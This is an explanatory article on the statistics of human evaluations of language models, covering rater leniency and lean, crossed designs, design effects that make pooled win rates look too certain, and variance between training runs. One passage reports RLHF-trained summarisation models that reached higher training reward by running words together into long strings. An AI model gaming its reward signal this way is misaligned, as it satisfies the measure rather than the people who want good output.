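# Separating rater, prompt and model effects in human evaluations of language models

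## What a human comparison of models measures and what makes it vary

Human evaluation of language models means asking people to judge the text that models produce, usually to find out which of two or more models does better. People may score each answer on a scale, such as 1 to 5, or see two answers side by side and vote for the one they prefer. Either way, the judgements vary for reasons besides the quality of the models. Some people score harshly, some prompts are hard to answer well, and the same person may give a different score on another day. From the 1960s on, psychologists built tools for separating these causes in school tests and laboratory experiments, and most of them also apply to evaluations of language models.

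Suppose a team fine-tunes a language model, or trains it further, by two different methods, producing model A and model B. The team writes 200 prompts, has both models answer each one, and hires 20 raters. Each rater judges 50 prompts, so five raters see each prompt. If the raters score every answer from 1 to 5, the study yields 2,000 ratings. If they instead vote between the two answers, it yields 1,000 votes, and the share of votes for B is B's win rate. In such studies, an item is one prompt together with the answers judged on it, and a condition is whatever the study compares, here A against B.

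Tests of alignment methods often produce data of this shape because the methods aim to satisfy human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's preferences between pairs of outputs, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to score well on the reward model. Since there is no answer key for what people prefer, the direct test of the training is to have people judge new outputs. People are expensive, so a small pool makes many judgments.

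*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed one such dataset, which OpenAI released with its work on training models to summarise. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles on 7-point scales. The 19 sources of the summaries were models trained with and without human feedback, human writers, and a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences. Agreement between raters was modest, with weighted kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy, although the bunching of scores near 7 lowers kappa.

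### The parts of a single rating

One rating from the imagined study is a sum of eight parts:

rating = overall mean + condition + rater + item + rater-by-condition + item-by-condition + rater-by-item + residual

For example, a rater named Ana might score two models' answers to a prompt that asks for advice on a tenancy dispute, giving model A's answer a 2 and model B's a 3. The table breaks both scores into parts, using invented numbers. In a real study, the team would see only the 2 and the 3.

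| Part | Example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | The average over all raters, prompts and models | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Condition | B is slightly better in general | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Rater | Ana scores harshly | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Item | The prompt is hard to answer well | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Rater-by-condition | Ana likes B's blunt style more than most raters do | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Item-by-condition | B is unusually good on legal questions | −0.2 | +0.2 |
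| Rater-by-item | Ana, once a housing lawyer, finds fault with any answer to this prompt | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Residual | Chance: a skipped sentence, a good mood | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Rating | | 2 | 3 |

The parts with "by" in their names are interactions. An interaction is what remains specific to a pairing after accounting for the general tendencies of both members. For example, Ana is harsh and B is good, but neither fact explains why Ana in particular likes B.

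The residual is whatever the other parts leave over, so the sum is true by definition. This includes Ana's reaction to B's answer to this one prompt, which we can separate from chance only if she rates the same answer more than once. The variance of a part across raters, items or repeated judgements is its variance component, and much of the statistics of human evaluation consists of estimating these components.

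Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, break down response times in a word-recognition task in the same way. For one constructed response of 475 milliseconds, they start from an average of 522.2 and subtract 19 for the condition, 28.3 for an easy word and 26.2 for a fast participant. They then add 11 because the condition helped that participant less than most, and noise accounts for the rest.

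The practice of splitting a score into components to judge how far to trust it comes from generalizability theory. Classical test theory had a single, undivided error term. In 1963 Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser redefined reliability as how well one can generalize from an observation to a "universe" of observations. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) extended the theory to several sources of error at once and gave a decomposition with the same structure as the one above. Its example is a person's weight. Someone takes the reading at 11:00, on the machine in Dr. King's office, with Nurse Thompson observing, but would have accepted another hour, machine or nurse. The person's "universe score" is the average over all acceptable readings.

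Most researchers date generalizability theory to a 1972 monograph, though Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, point out that the work behind it was mostly done in the 1960s. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the theory to automated language model pipelines, where the wording of the prompt, the sampling temperature and the choice of judge model are further sources of error.

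For the team with 20 raters, a model's universe score is the average rating it would get across all the raters and prompts the team could equally well have used. The raters and prompts are interchangeable in this sense, unlike models A and B.

### Fixed and random effects

An effect is fixed if the study includes all the levels the research question is about, and random if the levels are a sample from a larger population. The same factor can be either, depending on the question. Bross (2019), in *Using Mixed Effect Models to Analyze Acceptability Rating Data in Linguistics*, gives the example of two school classes with two teachers. The teacher is a fixed effect if the researcher wants to know which of these two teachers does better, and a random effect if the researcher wants to compare teaching methods regardless of who teaches.

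One way to tell whether an effect is fixed or random is to imagine running the study again. The team would test A and B again, but it would hire other raters and could write other prompts. Condition is therefore fixed, while rater and item are random. Every interaction that involves a rater or an item is also random, since a new rater would have different tastes. When rater is a random effect, the analyst mainly wants to know how much harshness varies across the population of raters Ana came from, rather than how harsh Ana is.

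Psychologists accepted early that the participants in an experiment are a sample, but they were slower to accept that the words and sentences are too. Herbert Clark argued this in "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy" (1973), building on work by Coleman from 1964. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) summarises the argument by saying that language materials have quirks just as people do, so a result may hold only for the materials tested. Baayen and colleagues add that no list could include every possible sentence, so any set of materials has to be a sample. The same is true of the prompts in a model comparison, where two hundred prompts stand in for an unlimited number of requests.

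Raaijmakers and colleagues replied to Clark in 1999 that experimenters seldom pick items at random for each condition, and that careful matching or counterbalancing greatly reduces the bias Clark described (summarised in lecture slides by Schuurman, 2011). A model comparison gets much of this benefit automatically, because both models answer the same prompts and a hard prompt lowers both models' scores. But using the same prompts only controls for difficulty. If B is unusually good on legal questions and the team happened to write many of them, B's lead will shrink on a set with fewer, however well balanced the original study was.

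### Crossed and nested designs

How items are assigned to raters determines which parts of the variation an analyst can separate. Several raters judge the same items in a crossed design, while each rater judges a different set of items in a nested design. The table shows both designs for four raters and eight prompts, along with a third in which each rater sees only one of the models.

| Rater | Crossed | Nested | Split by model |
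|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Prompts 1–8, A and B | Prompts 1–2, A and B | Prompts 1–8, A only |
| Ben | Prompts 1–8, A and B | Prompts 3–4, A and B | Prompts 1–8, A only |
| Chen | Prompts 1–8, A and B | Prompts 5–6, A and B | Prompts 1–8, B only |
| Dina | Prompts 1–8, A and B | Prompts 7–8, A and B | Prompts 1–8, B only |

If everyone in the crossed design gives low scores on prompts 1 and 2, those prompts are hard, and if Ana gives low scores throughout, she is harsh. In the nested design only Ana has seen prompts 1 and 2, so her low scores there could mean either that the prompts are hard or that she is harsh. Her preferences are ambiguous in the same way. If she favours B on her two prompts, she may tend to prefer B, or the prompts may suit it. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, report that Cronbach and his co-authors recommended crossed designs for this reason in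 most cases where the aim is to estimate variance components.

Many studies fall in between, like the imagined one with five raters per prompt, and they need overlap in the items that raters score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that if one group of raters scores a set of items that no other rater scores, the data are only weakly linked, which causes problems in estimation. In the OpenAI data, many summaries had a single rater, but the raters shared enough articles and summaries to connect the raters to one another.

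### Leniency and lean

Subtract Ana's score for A from her score for B. The overall mean, her harshness, the difficulty of the prompt and her quarrel with any answer to it appear in both scores, and so they drop out. Four parts remain:

3 − 2 = 0.2 (condition) + 0.6 (rater-by-condition) + 0.4 (item-by-condition) − 0.2 (residual)

Ana prefers B by one point, but only 0.2 of that is a general difference between the models. The result would be the same if she were the most generous rater in the pool.

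A rater's leniency is how high or low they score overall, and their lean is how far their preference between the models departs from the average preference. Leniency cancels as long as the rater judges both models on the same prompts, but lean remains because it is itself a difference between A and B. Giving Ana more prompts doesn't remove her lean. Over 50 prompts, the chance part and the item-by-condition part of her average shrink towards zero, while her lean stays at 0.6. Averaging it out requires other raters, with leans in both directions.

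Statisticians call the leniency term a random intercept and the lean term a random slope. Bross explains the names with two people who score two sentences from 1 to 7. If one gives 2 and 7 and the other gives 1 and 6, lines drawn through their scores start at different heights but run parallel. If the other person instead gives 1 and 4, the lines have different slopes, and the two people disagree about how much better the second sentence is. In the split-by-model layout, differences in leniency alone can give two equally good models different averages, because Ana and Ben's standards affect only A's average and Chen and Dina's affect only B's.

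A head-to-head vote records only which answer the rater prefers, so it is unaffected by the rater's leniency but can still reflect a lean toward one system. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy population in which 65% of people always prefer system B. Votes in this population depend only on lean, so a second vote from the same person repeats the first. An analyst who counts the two as independent will be more certain than the data allow.

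For a rater's leniency to cancel out on a rating scale, the scale must also leave room above the scores the rater usually gives. A rater who gives nearly every answer the top score can't show that one was better. This is a practical concern because most raters in the OpenAI data seldom used the lower scores and tended towards 7, especially for accuracy and coherence.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports a fully crossed study in which three annotators rated the emojis that language models produced for a set of sentences. Of the variance from random effects and residual error, annotators' leniency accounted for 29.1%, the annotator-by-item interaction for 22.9%, item difficulty for 7.3% and the residual for 32.6%. That leaves about 8% for interactions with the model. In a separate breakdown that also includes differences between models, leniency accounted for 22.1% of the total variation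 and the choice of model for 0.7%.

The large differences in leniency do not affect the ranking, because every annotator rated every model. The small remainder is more troubling. Leaving out one annotator changed the winner in two of the three cases, and Claude-3-Haiku, third with the full panel, came first, fourth or last depending on who was left out. In a crossed design, removing a harsh annotator raises every model's average by the same amount, so these changes in rank must come from lean and chance rather than leniency.

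Lean can also be much larger than general tendency. Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers each saw 20 survivors of a disaster and two raters scored the survivors' anxiety from the interviews. The survivors correspond to the models in a model comparison. The variance component was 0.49 for an interviewer's general tendency and 1.82 for the survivor-by-interviewer interaction, which corresponds to lean. The interaction component was almost as large as the 1.84 for real differences between survivors. Both interviewer estimates come from only two interviewers, and Shavelson and Webb themselves call the instability of such estimates the theory's Achilles heel.

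Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that individual raters' severity varied with the source of the summaries, as it would if raters favored particular sources. T5 had the highest raw average of the models, but after adjustment for the raters, two models trained on human feedback ranked above every other source, including the human-written summaries. This change is hard to interpret. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they rated, so differences in leniency alone should have changed the ranking very little. Many of the severity estimates rest on few ratings, and the analysis fitted each source separately because a joint analysis could not be estimated, so the fitting may have contributed to the new order along with the raters.

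Analysts do not always include a term for a rater's lean towards particular models. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised fine-tuning, each participant gave 16 ratings from 0 to 100, one for each of four models in each of four domains. The main equation for the ratings has a term for the participant's leniency but none for lean, although four ratings per model from each person would probably have been enough to estimate one. Barr and colleagues argue, from theory and simulations, that when people do differ in lean, an analysis with only leniency terms can produce false positives at a catastrophic rate.

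## How pooled votes make a win rate look more certain than it is

A head-to-head study usually ends in one number, such as model B winning 55% of 1,000 votes. Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty in that number by pooling the votes and treating them like 1,000 coin tosses. If B's true win rate is p, the standard error of its share of wins in N independent votes is √(p(1 − p)/N). This formula is correct when every vote comes from a different rater judging a different prompt. But in most studies a few people cast all the votes, and the true standard error can be more than twice as large as this formula gives.

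### The variance of a win rate

Suppose R raters each vote once on the same I prompts, which makes N = R × I votes. Score a vote 1 if it goes to B and 0 if it goes to A. Each vote is then a sum of four parts:

vote = p + rater + prompt + residual

The rater part is how much more or less often a rater votes for B than the average rater does. A rater with a part of +0.10 votes for B ten percentage points more often. The prompt part is how much more or less often B wins on a prompt than on the average prompt. The residual is everything else, including a rater's reaction to a particular prompt.

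The win rate is the average of all N votes. Each rater's part appears in I of those votes, so there are only R different rater parts to average, and the variance of their average is the rater variance divided by R. In the same way, there are only I different prompt parts. The residual alone differs from vote to vote and gets the full benefit of N votes. The parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

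variance of win rate = rater variance/R + prompt variance/I + residual variance/(R × I)

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) derives a version that holds for any pattern of who judged what. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2012) extends it to any number of crossed factors.

A score of 0 or 1 with average p has variance p(1 − p), so the rater, prompt and residual variances add up to p(1 − p). The coin-toss formula divides this total by N, which divides each of the three variances by N. This is right for the residual, but it divides the rater variance by 1,000 in a study with only ten raters.

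### Ten raters and a hundred prompts

Suppose 10 raters all vote on the same 100 prompts, and the standard deviation (SD) is 0.10 for the rater parts and 0.15 for the prompt parts. A rater SD of 0.10 means that if the models are equally good overall, about one rater in six prefers B at least 60% of the time. The variance of a single vote is 0.25 when the win rate is near 50%. Subtracting the rater variance (0.01) and the prompt variance (0.0225) leaves 0.2175 for the residual.

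| Source | Variance in one vote | Divide by | Variance in the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.0100 | 10 | 0.001000 |
| Prompts | 0.0225 | 100 | 0.000225 |
| Residual | 0.2175 | 1,000 | 0.000218 |
| Total | 0.2500 | | 0.001443 |

The win rate has a variance of 0.001443, so its standard error is 3.8 percentage points. The coin-toss formula gives a variance of 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025 and a standard error of only 1.6 points. Differences between raters account for 4% of the variance of a single vote but 69% of the variance of the win rate.

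Suppose B wins 55% of the votes. Pooling them gives z = 3.2, a p-value of 0.002 and a 95% interval from 52% to 58%. With the correct standard error, z is 1.3, the p-value is 0.19 and the interval runs from 48% to 62%. An analyst who pools the votes would therefore report a clear win for B, even though A could still be better.

If the two models are equally good, the pooled test still gives a significant difference whenever the win rate is more than 3.1 points from 50%. With a true standard error of 3.8 points, this happens in about 41% of studies instead of the intended 5%. This calculation assumes that the result should hold for other raters and prompts of the same kind, not only those in the study.

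### Design effect and effective sample size

The design effect is the true variance of the win rate divided by the variance it would have if all votes were independent. In the example, it is 0.001443/0.00025, or about 5.8. Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent votes that would be equally informative. For the 1,000 votes in the example, the effective sample size is about 173.

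Textbooks usually give the design effect for one kind of cluster, as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the intraclass correlation between two observations in the same cluster. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to safety tests in which many prompts come from one template. With a correlation of 0.1, ten prompts per template give a design effect of 1.9, and 25 give 3.4. Votes have two kinds of cluster, so the formula needs a term for each:

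design effect = 1 + (I − 1) × rater correlation + (R − 1) × prompt correlation

In the example, two votes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, and two votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.0225/0.25 = 0.09. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.04 + 9 × 0.09 ≈ 5.8. The rater correlation adds 3.96 to this total, even though it is small, because each vote shares its rater with 99 others. The prompt correlation is more than twice as large but adds only 0.81, because each vote shares its prompt with nine others.

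One rater's votes can also replace only a limited number of independent votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the number of votes a single cluster, here one rater's votes, must supply to match n independent ones as n(1 − ρ)/(1 − nρ), where ρ is the correlation between votes in the cluster. At a correlation of 0.04, matching 20 independent votes takes 96 votes from one rater, and matching 25 is impossible because the denominator reaches zero. Ten such raters therefore cannot provide more information than 250 independent votes, however many prompts they judge.

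The gap is widest in very large datasets, such as the Netflix collection of about 100 million film ratings that Owen uses. A typical rating in it shares its film with about 56,200 ratings and its customer with 646. The coin-toss approach understates the films' contribution to the variance of the average rating by a factor of about 56,200. As far as differences between films go, the 100 million ratings are as informative as one rating each of about 1,800 films.

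### False positives in simulated studies

The 41% in the example depends on the standard deviations assumed. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) estimated the standard deviations from real ratings. For each of two qualities, coherence and repetition, 60 crowdworkers scored summaries of 100 news articles on a seven-point scale. The summaries came from four systems, plus the reference summaries. Steen and Markert fitted a statistical model to these scores to estimate how much annotators vary in leniency and lean, and how much documents vary in the corresponding ways.

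Steen and Markert then used the fitted model to simulate ratings with no true differences between systems, so any significant result was a false positive. Every simulated study had 100 documents and three judgements per summary, but the total number of annotators ranged from 3 to 300. They simulated 2,000 studies for each design and analysed them with a t-test and a randomisation test, both at the 5% level.

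With three annotators who each judged everything, the tests showed a difference in about 40% of studies. With 60 annotators, the rate was still about 3 points too high. It fell to 5% only when 300 annotators judged one document each and the analysis first averaged the three judgements of each document. The 40% is close to the 41% above only by coincidence, since the two cases differ in the number of raters and the kind of judgement. But both show that the number of raters matters even when the number of judgements stays the same.

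The choice of analysis makes a similar difference in real ratings. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, 19 of 28 pairs of models differ significantly under the usual paired test over sentences, but none do under a test that treats the three annotators as the sample. The second test has very little power with three people, so its result doesn't show that the models are equal. But the 19 significant differences depend on assuming that other annotators would share these three people's preferences.

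### How papers report their raters

A reader can judge the risk only if the paper gives the number of annotators. A study with three judgements of each of 100 summaries may have had three annotators or 300, the two extremes in the simulation. Steen and Markert surveyed 58 papers on summarisation systems from 2017 to 2019, which contained 95 human evaluations. Only 26 of these evaluations described the design in full, including 6 of the 49 that used crowdworkers, and 58 evaluations did not give the total number of annotators. About half reported no statistical analysis, and most of the others used t-tests or analysis of variance, which treat the judgements as independent.

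More recent papers are only somewhat better at reporting the number of annotators. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) hand-coded 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer generated texts, and 23% did not give the number. Card and colleagues found it missing from 28% of the experiments they examined from a 2019 conference. The two counts cover different kinds of paper, so the comparison is rough.

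Among the recent papers that gave a number, three annotators was both the median and the most common choice. The median sample was 170 items. This puts the typical study at the end of Steen and Markert's range where pooled tests do worst. Only 9% of the papers reported statistical metrics, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size. Most of them report a difference between models and leave the reader to assume it would hold up, so they can't have misused a significance test.

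In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved steadily until 2021 and more slowly after 2022. Throughout the period, papers gave less detail about annotators who evaluated models than about those who built datasets.

Some recent work on alignment does account for repeated raters. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a dataset for aligning models with values from several countries, analyses votes with random effects for participants and questions. Its model beats the untuned baseline with an estimated probability of 0.66 (z = 4.26). *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses the coin-toss formula but sets N to the number of participants, 107, which gives a win rate of 39.1% plus or minus 9.2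 points in a choice among four methods. Counting people instead of votes accounts for repeated votes by the same rater, but the interval still omits the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

The strength of the evidence behind a very small p-value depends on whether the test compares annotators or individual ratings. *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on preference training for image generators, reports 9,600 ratings from 15 annotators and an improvement over every baseline at p < 0.001 on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If the test compares 15 averages, one per annotator, it can reach that level only when nearly all 15 favour the same method, which would be strong evidence. If it compares thousands of individual ratings, a few annotators with strong preferences could produce the same result. With three annotators, a test on per-annotator averages can never produce a p-value below 0.25.

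### Overstated precision and overstated leads

Pooling votes makes a team too confident in its win rate. In a balanced study, clustering does not make the estimated difference too large, although researchers say that it "inflates" results. If many teams repeated the 10-by-100 study with new raters and prompts, their win rates would average out to the true one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same distinction in a model where some annotations come from raters working under conditions that shift their preferences. In that model, correlation between annotators reduces the effective sample size but leaves the average shift unchanged.

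Publishing only significant results inflates the reported lead. In the 10-by-100 study, no win rate between 46.9% and 53.1% is significant under the pooled test. If B's true win rate were 52%, about 48% of such studies would be significant. Those favouring B would report an average win rate of 55.8%, which makes B's lead look nearly three times its true size. Almost one in five of the significant results would favour A.

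Card and colleagues follow Gelman and Carlin in describing both errors. An exaggerated effect is a Type M error (for magnitude), and a reversed one is a Type S error (for sign). In their toy population, 65% of people prefer system B. Researchers would detect this preference more than 80% of the time with a sample of 100 people, and about 30% of the time with a sample of 25. With 25 people, at least 18 must choose B for an exact test to reach significance, so B's share is 72% or more in every significant result in its favour.

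Correcting the standard error doesn't stop significant results from exaggerating the difference between models. With the 10-by-100 design and a true win rate of 52%, only about 8% of studies reach significance under the correct test, instead of 48%. But significance requires a win rate at least 7.4 points from 50%, so the few significant studies that favour B show an average win rate of about 59%. The remedies are to publish results whatever their significance and to run studies large enough to detect the differences that matter.

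Raters who cast many votes can also distort a lead. Suppose one of ten raters casts 550 of the 1,000 votes and the other nine cast 50 each. If the busy rater chooses B 60% of the time and the others split evenly, B's pooled win rate is 55.5%, while the average of the ten raters' own win rates for B is 51%. Owen's formula accounts for this imbalance by calculating an effective number of raters, which is the square of the total number of votes divided by the sum of the squares of each rater's vote count. Here it is 1,000,000/325,000, or about three.

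An imbalance in how often raters vote adds noise, but it creates a consistent bias only when the people who vote most also tend to have particular preferences. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, study a related problem, in which users choose which answers to rate. Their method models which answers get a rating, uses that model to correct the average score, and treats each user as a cluster. It works only if the recorded features of the users and conversations explain who leaves a rating, and its mathematical guarantee does not cover data that one user dominates.

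### A check for a published win rate

A reader can turn the variance formula round and ask how much raters would have to differ in lean for a published result to lose its significance. Call the lead over 50% d, so that a win rate of 55% gives d = 0.05. The result is significant at the 5% level if the standard error is below d/1.96. Leaving out the variation between prompts, which favours the published result, the rater SD that would overturn it is approximately

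critical rater SD = √( R × [ (d/1.96)² − 0.25/N ] )

For a 55% win rate from 10 raters and 1,000 votes, (0.05/1.96)² is 0.00065. Subtracting 0.00025 leaves 0.0004, multiplying by 10 gives 0.004, and the square root is 0.063. A rater SD of 6.3 points is therefore enough to make the lead statistically insignificant. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the lead wouldn't be significant even if the votes were independent. The table gives the critical SD, in percentage points, for studies with 1,000 votes.

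| Raters | 55% win rate | 60% win rate | 65% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 8.4 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 15.3 | 23.7 |
| 30 | 11.0 | 26.6 | 41.0 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 48.5 | none (SD cannot exceed 50) |

The next step is to compare the critical SD with a plausible one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among RLHF annotators. Single evaluations give some guide. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), the estimates for readers' overall preferences between stories correspond to rater SDs of roughly 12 to 19 points. Those estimates come from seven readers of fiction, and raters who check factual answers may well differ less. For SDs in this range, a 55% win rate in 1,000 votes is secure with 100 raters but not with 30 or fewer. A 60% win rate from ten raters is secure if the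 SD is 12 points but not if it is 19.

If a paper doesn't give the number of raters, R, the reader can choose a plausible SD and solve for R. A 55% win rate in 1,000 votes needs about 36 raters to differ from 50% at the 5% significance level if the SD is 12 points, and about 90 if it is 19. If some raters voted far more than others, the effective number of raters should replace R.

Some papers report each rater's win rate, so the reader can estimate the SD between raters directly after removing the spread due to chance. With 100 votes per rater, chance produces an SD of about 5 points, so an observed SD of 11 points implies a true SD of about √(11² − 5²), or 9.8 points.

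## Deciding what the result should hold for, and laying out the study

The standard errors in the last section are for a result meant to hold for other raters and other prompts of the same kind. A team can also make a narrower claim, which needs less evidence, or a broader one about the training methods behind the models, which needs more. The team has to choose before collecting any votes, because the claim determines how many people to hire, how many models to train and what to record.

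### These raters and prompts, or others like them

In the study with 10 raters and 100 prompts, B won 55% of the votes, and most of the uncertainty came from differences between raters. If the claim is only about those ten raters, their preferences are part of what the study measures, so the standard error should not include rater variance. Likewise, it should not include prompt variance if the claim is only about those 100 prompts.

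| The claim covers | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Other raters, other prompts | 3.8 | 48% to 62% |
| Other raters, these prompts | 3.5 | 48% to 62% |
| These raters, other prompts | 2.1 | 51% to 59% |
| These raters, these prompts | 1.5 at most | 52% to 58% |

The last standard error is an upper limit because the residual includes raters' lasting reactions to particular prompts, which would recur if the same people judged the same prompts again. The last interval matches the one from the coin-toss formula, so pooling the votes gives about the right interval for the claim that these ten people preferred B on these 100 prompts, but most readers want to know more than that.

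Treating raters as fixed is legitimate when the study is meant to measure the panel's own opinion. Suppose a hospital will adopt whichever model its four senior pharmacists prefer, and the same four will go on reviewing the model's answers. How other pharmacists would vote doesn't matter to the hospital. A published claim should then name the panel and imply nothing about other experts. Having too few raters to estimate how much they vary is a bad reason to treat them as fixed, because readers will generalise from the result anyway.

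Even expert raters are not interchangeable. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of machine translations from professional translators who do this work regularly. For each pair of raters, they compared how the two ranked the systems over all the documents both had judged. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.69 for English–German and 0.85 for English–Chinese. Assuming no ties, two raters disagreed on average about the order of roughly one pair of systems in six for German and one in thirteen for Chinese. Some of this disagreement was due to chance.

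A study should seldom aim for a result that holds only for a fixed set of prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives two examples where this aim is appropriate, a driving-theory test with published questions and a list of specific open problems. Developers who test each new version of a model on the same prompts also have some reason to treat them as fixed, but the model can then improve on those prompts without improving on others.

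A team that samples its raters has to say which population they come from. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US, balanced by age, ethnicity and politics, to compare 28 models in pairs. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Between the same age groups in the UK, it fell from second to tenth. A study with only young raters would have overestimated how highly the general public rates the model.

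Petrova and colleagues weighted their results to match census data, which is possible only if researchers record each rater's demographic group. Weighting can't correct for other ways that people who sign up for paid online studies differ from everyone else.

### Two models or two training methods

Raters compare the outputs of two trained models, but papers on alignment usually claim that one training method works better than another. The same method produces a different model when the random seed changes. The seed is a number that sets, among other things, the order in which the model sees its training examples. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish between an artifact, which is one particular trained model, and the procedure that created it.

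For a claim about methods, training runs are another random factor, nested in method because each run uses only one method. If the team trains only one model with each method, the difference between models A and B is the difference between the methods plus the chance difference between the two runs. No analysis of the votes can separate these, because neither method has a second run to show how much runs vary.

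Suppose people judge every model against the same reference answers, and the true win rates of training runs using the same method have a standard deviation of 3 points. With K runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is at least 3 × √(2/K) points, however many votes the team collects. That is 4.2 points with one run per method and 1.9 with five, so a lead of 8 points between two single runs could be due to luck in training.

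An SD of 3 points is somewhat higher than most of the available measurements, all of which use automatic scores. The closest of these to a human win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. *DACE* (2026) reports three runs for each of two methods of safety training, with SDs of 0.7 and 1.1 points on this benchmark. The gap of 2.8 points between the methods has a standard error of about 0.8 from variation between runs, so it is probably real.

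Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, measured accuracy on school mathematics problems for five training methods, with three runs each. The standard deviation across runs was between 0.2 and 1.8 points, depending on the method. One method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Two DPO runs on a model twice the size scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

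Li's earlier runs show how replication can fail unnoticed. The training software ignored the seed and used the same data order every time, so repeated runs of most methods were exact copies. In a comparison of 20 DPO variants, accuracy had SDs of 0.6 to 5.1 points, but for 12 variants all five runs ended with an identical loss, so it is unclear how much of that spread came from training. A team should check that its runs have produced different models before counting them as separate.

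An SD is also a poor guide to the risk that a run fails outright. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to summarise, with four seeds at each of three model sizes. Two runs at the smallest size reached higher rewards in training than the others, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. These models had learned to run words together into long strings.

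A statistically significant effect in one training run doesn't show that the effect will hold in others. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with the same reinforcement-learning objective. The measured effect on its behaviour was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant on its own.

#### Pairing runs and resampling seeds

A team can learn more from each training run by starting both methods from the same saved models (checkpoints) and comparing the two results from each checkpoint. Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 copies of the language model BERT with different seeds, and the copies ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 on a measure of gender bias. The researchers then trained each copy further on sentences with swapped pronouns. Because they compared each copy with itself before the extra training, the average fall of 0.162 was clear (p = 0.001) despite the wide range.

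They proposed the multi-bootstrap to calculate such p-values. It randomly resamples the study's seeds with replacement, separately resamples the test examples, and recalculates the difference between the methods. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference varies. In a paired study both methods use the same draw of seeds, while in an unpaired study each gets its own.

Sellam and colleagues also made an unpaired comparison between the extra training and pretraining from scratch on the altered data. Resampling both seeds and examples gave p = 0.132. Resampling only examples gave 0.053, and resampling only seeds gave 0.005, which would have looked like a clear result. Resampling can't account for training variance in a study with one run per method, because every draw returns the same run and the variance appears to be zero.

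#### What counts as a run

In RLHF, chance also enters when developers train the reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy, but built on models pretrained with different random seeds, gave the highest score to different outputs out of 16 more than half the time. Five reinforcement-learning runs that share one reward model will therefore understate how much the full method varies. If the claim covers the whole method, the team should repeat the reward model's training too.

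Developers often keep the best of several training runs, as the *Tulu 3* (2024) team did with its supervised fine-tuning. This makes sense for a release but biases a comparison of methods. The best of five runs scores on average 1.16 standard deviations (SDs) above the mean, or 3.5 points if the SD is 3. If the developers chose that run for the same qualities that the raters judge, an equally good rival method trained only once would score that much lower on average.

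Repeated training is expensive. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used five seeds for models of up to 20 billion parameters but only one at 70 billion. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests using the variation between the last few checkpoints of one run as a cheaper substitute. This would miss failures like those of the small summarisation models, since all the late checkpoints of a bad run are likely to be bad. A team that can afford only one run per method can still publish a sound comparison of two models, as long as it doesn't present it as a comparison of methods.

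### Several outputs for one prompt

A trained model usually gives a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, because it picks words at random according to their probabilities. If the team draws one answer per model and shows the pair to all ten raters, a model can lose all ten votes because of one unlucky answer. The analyst then can't tell whether the model is weak on that prompt or just wrote one bad answer.

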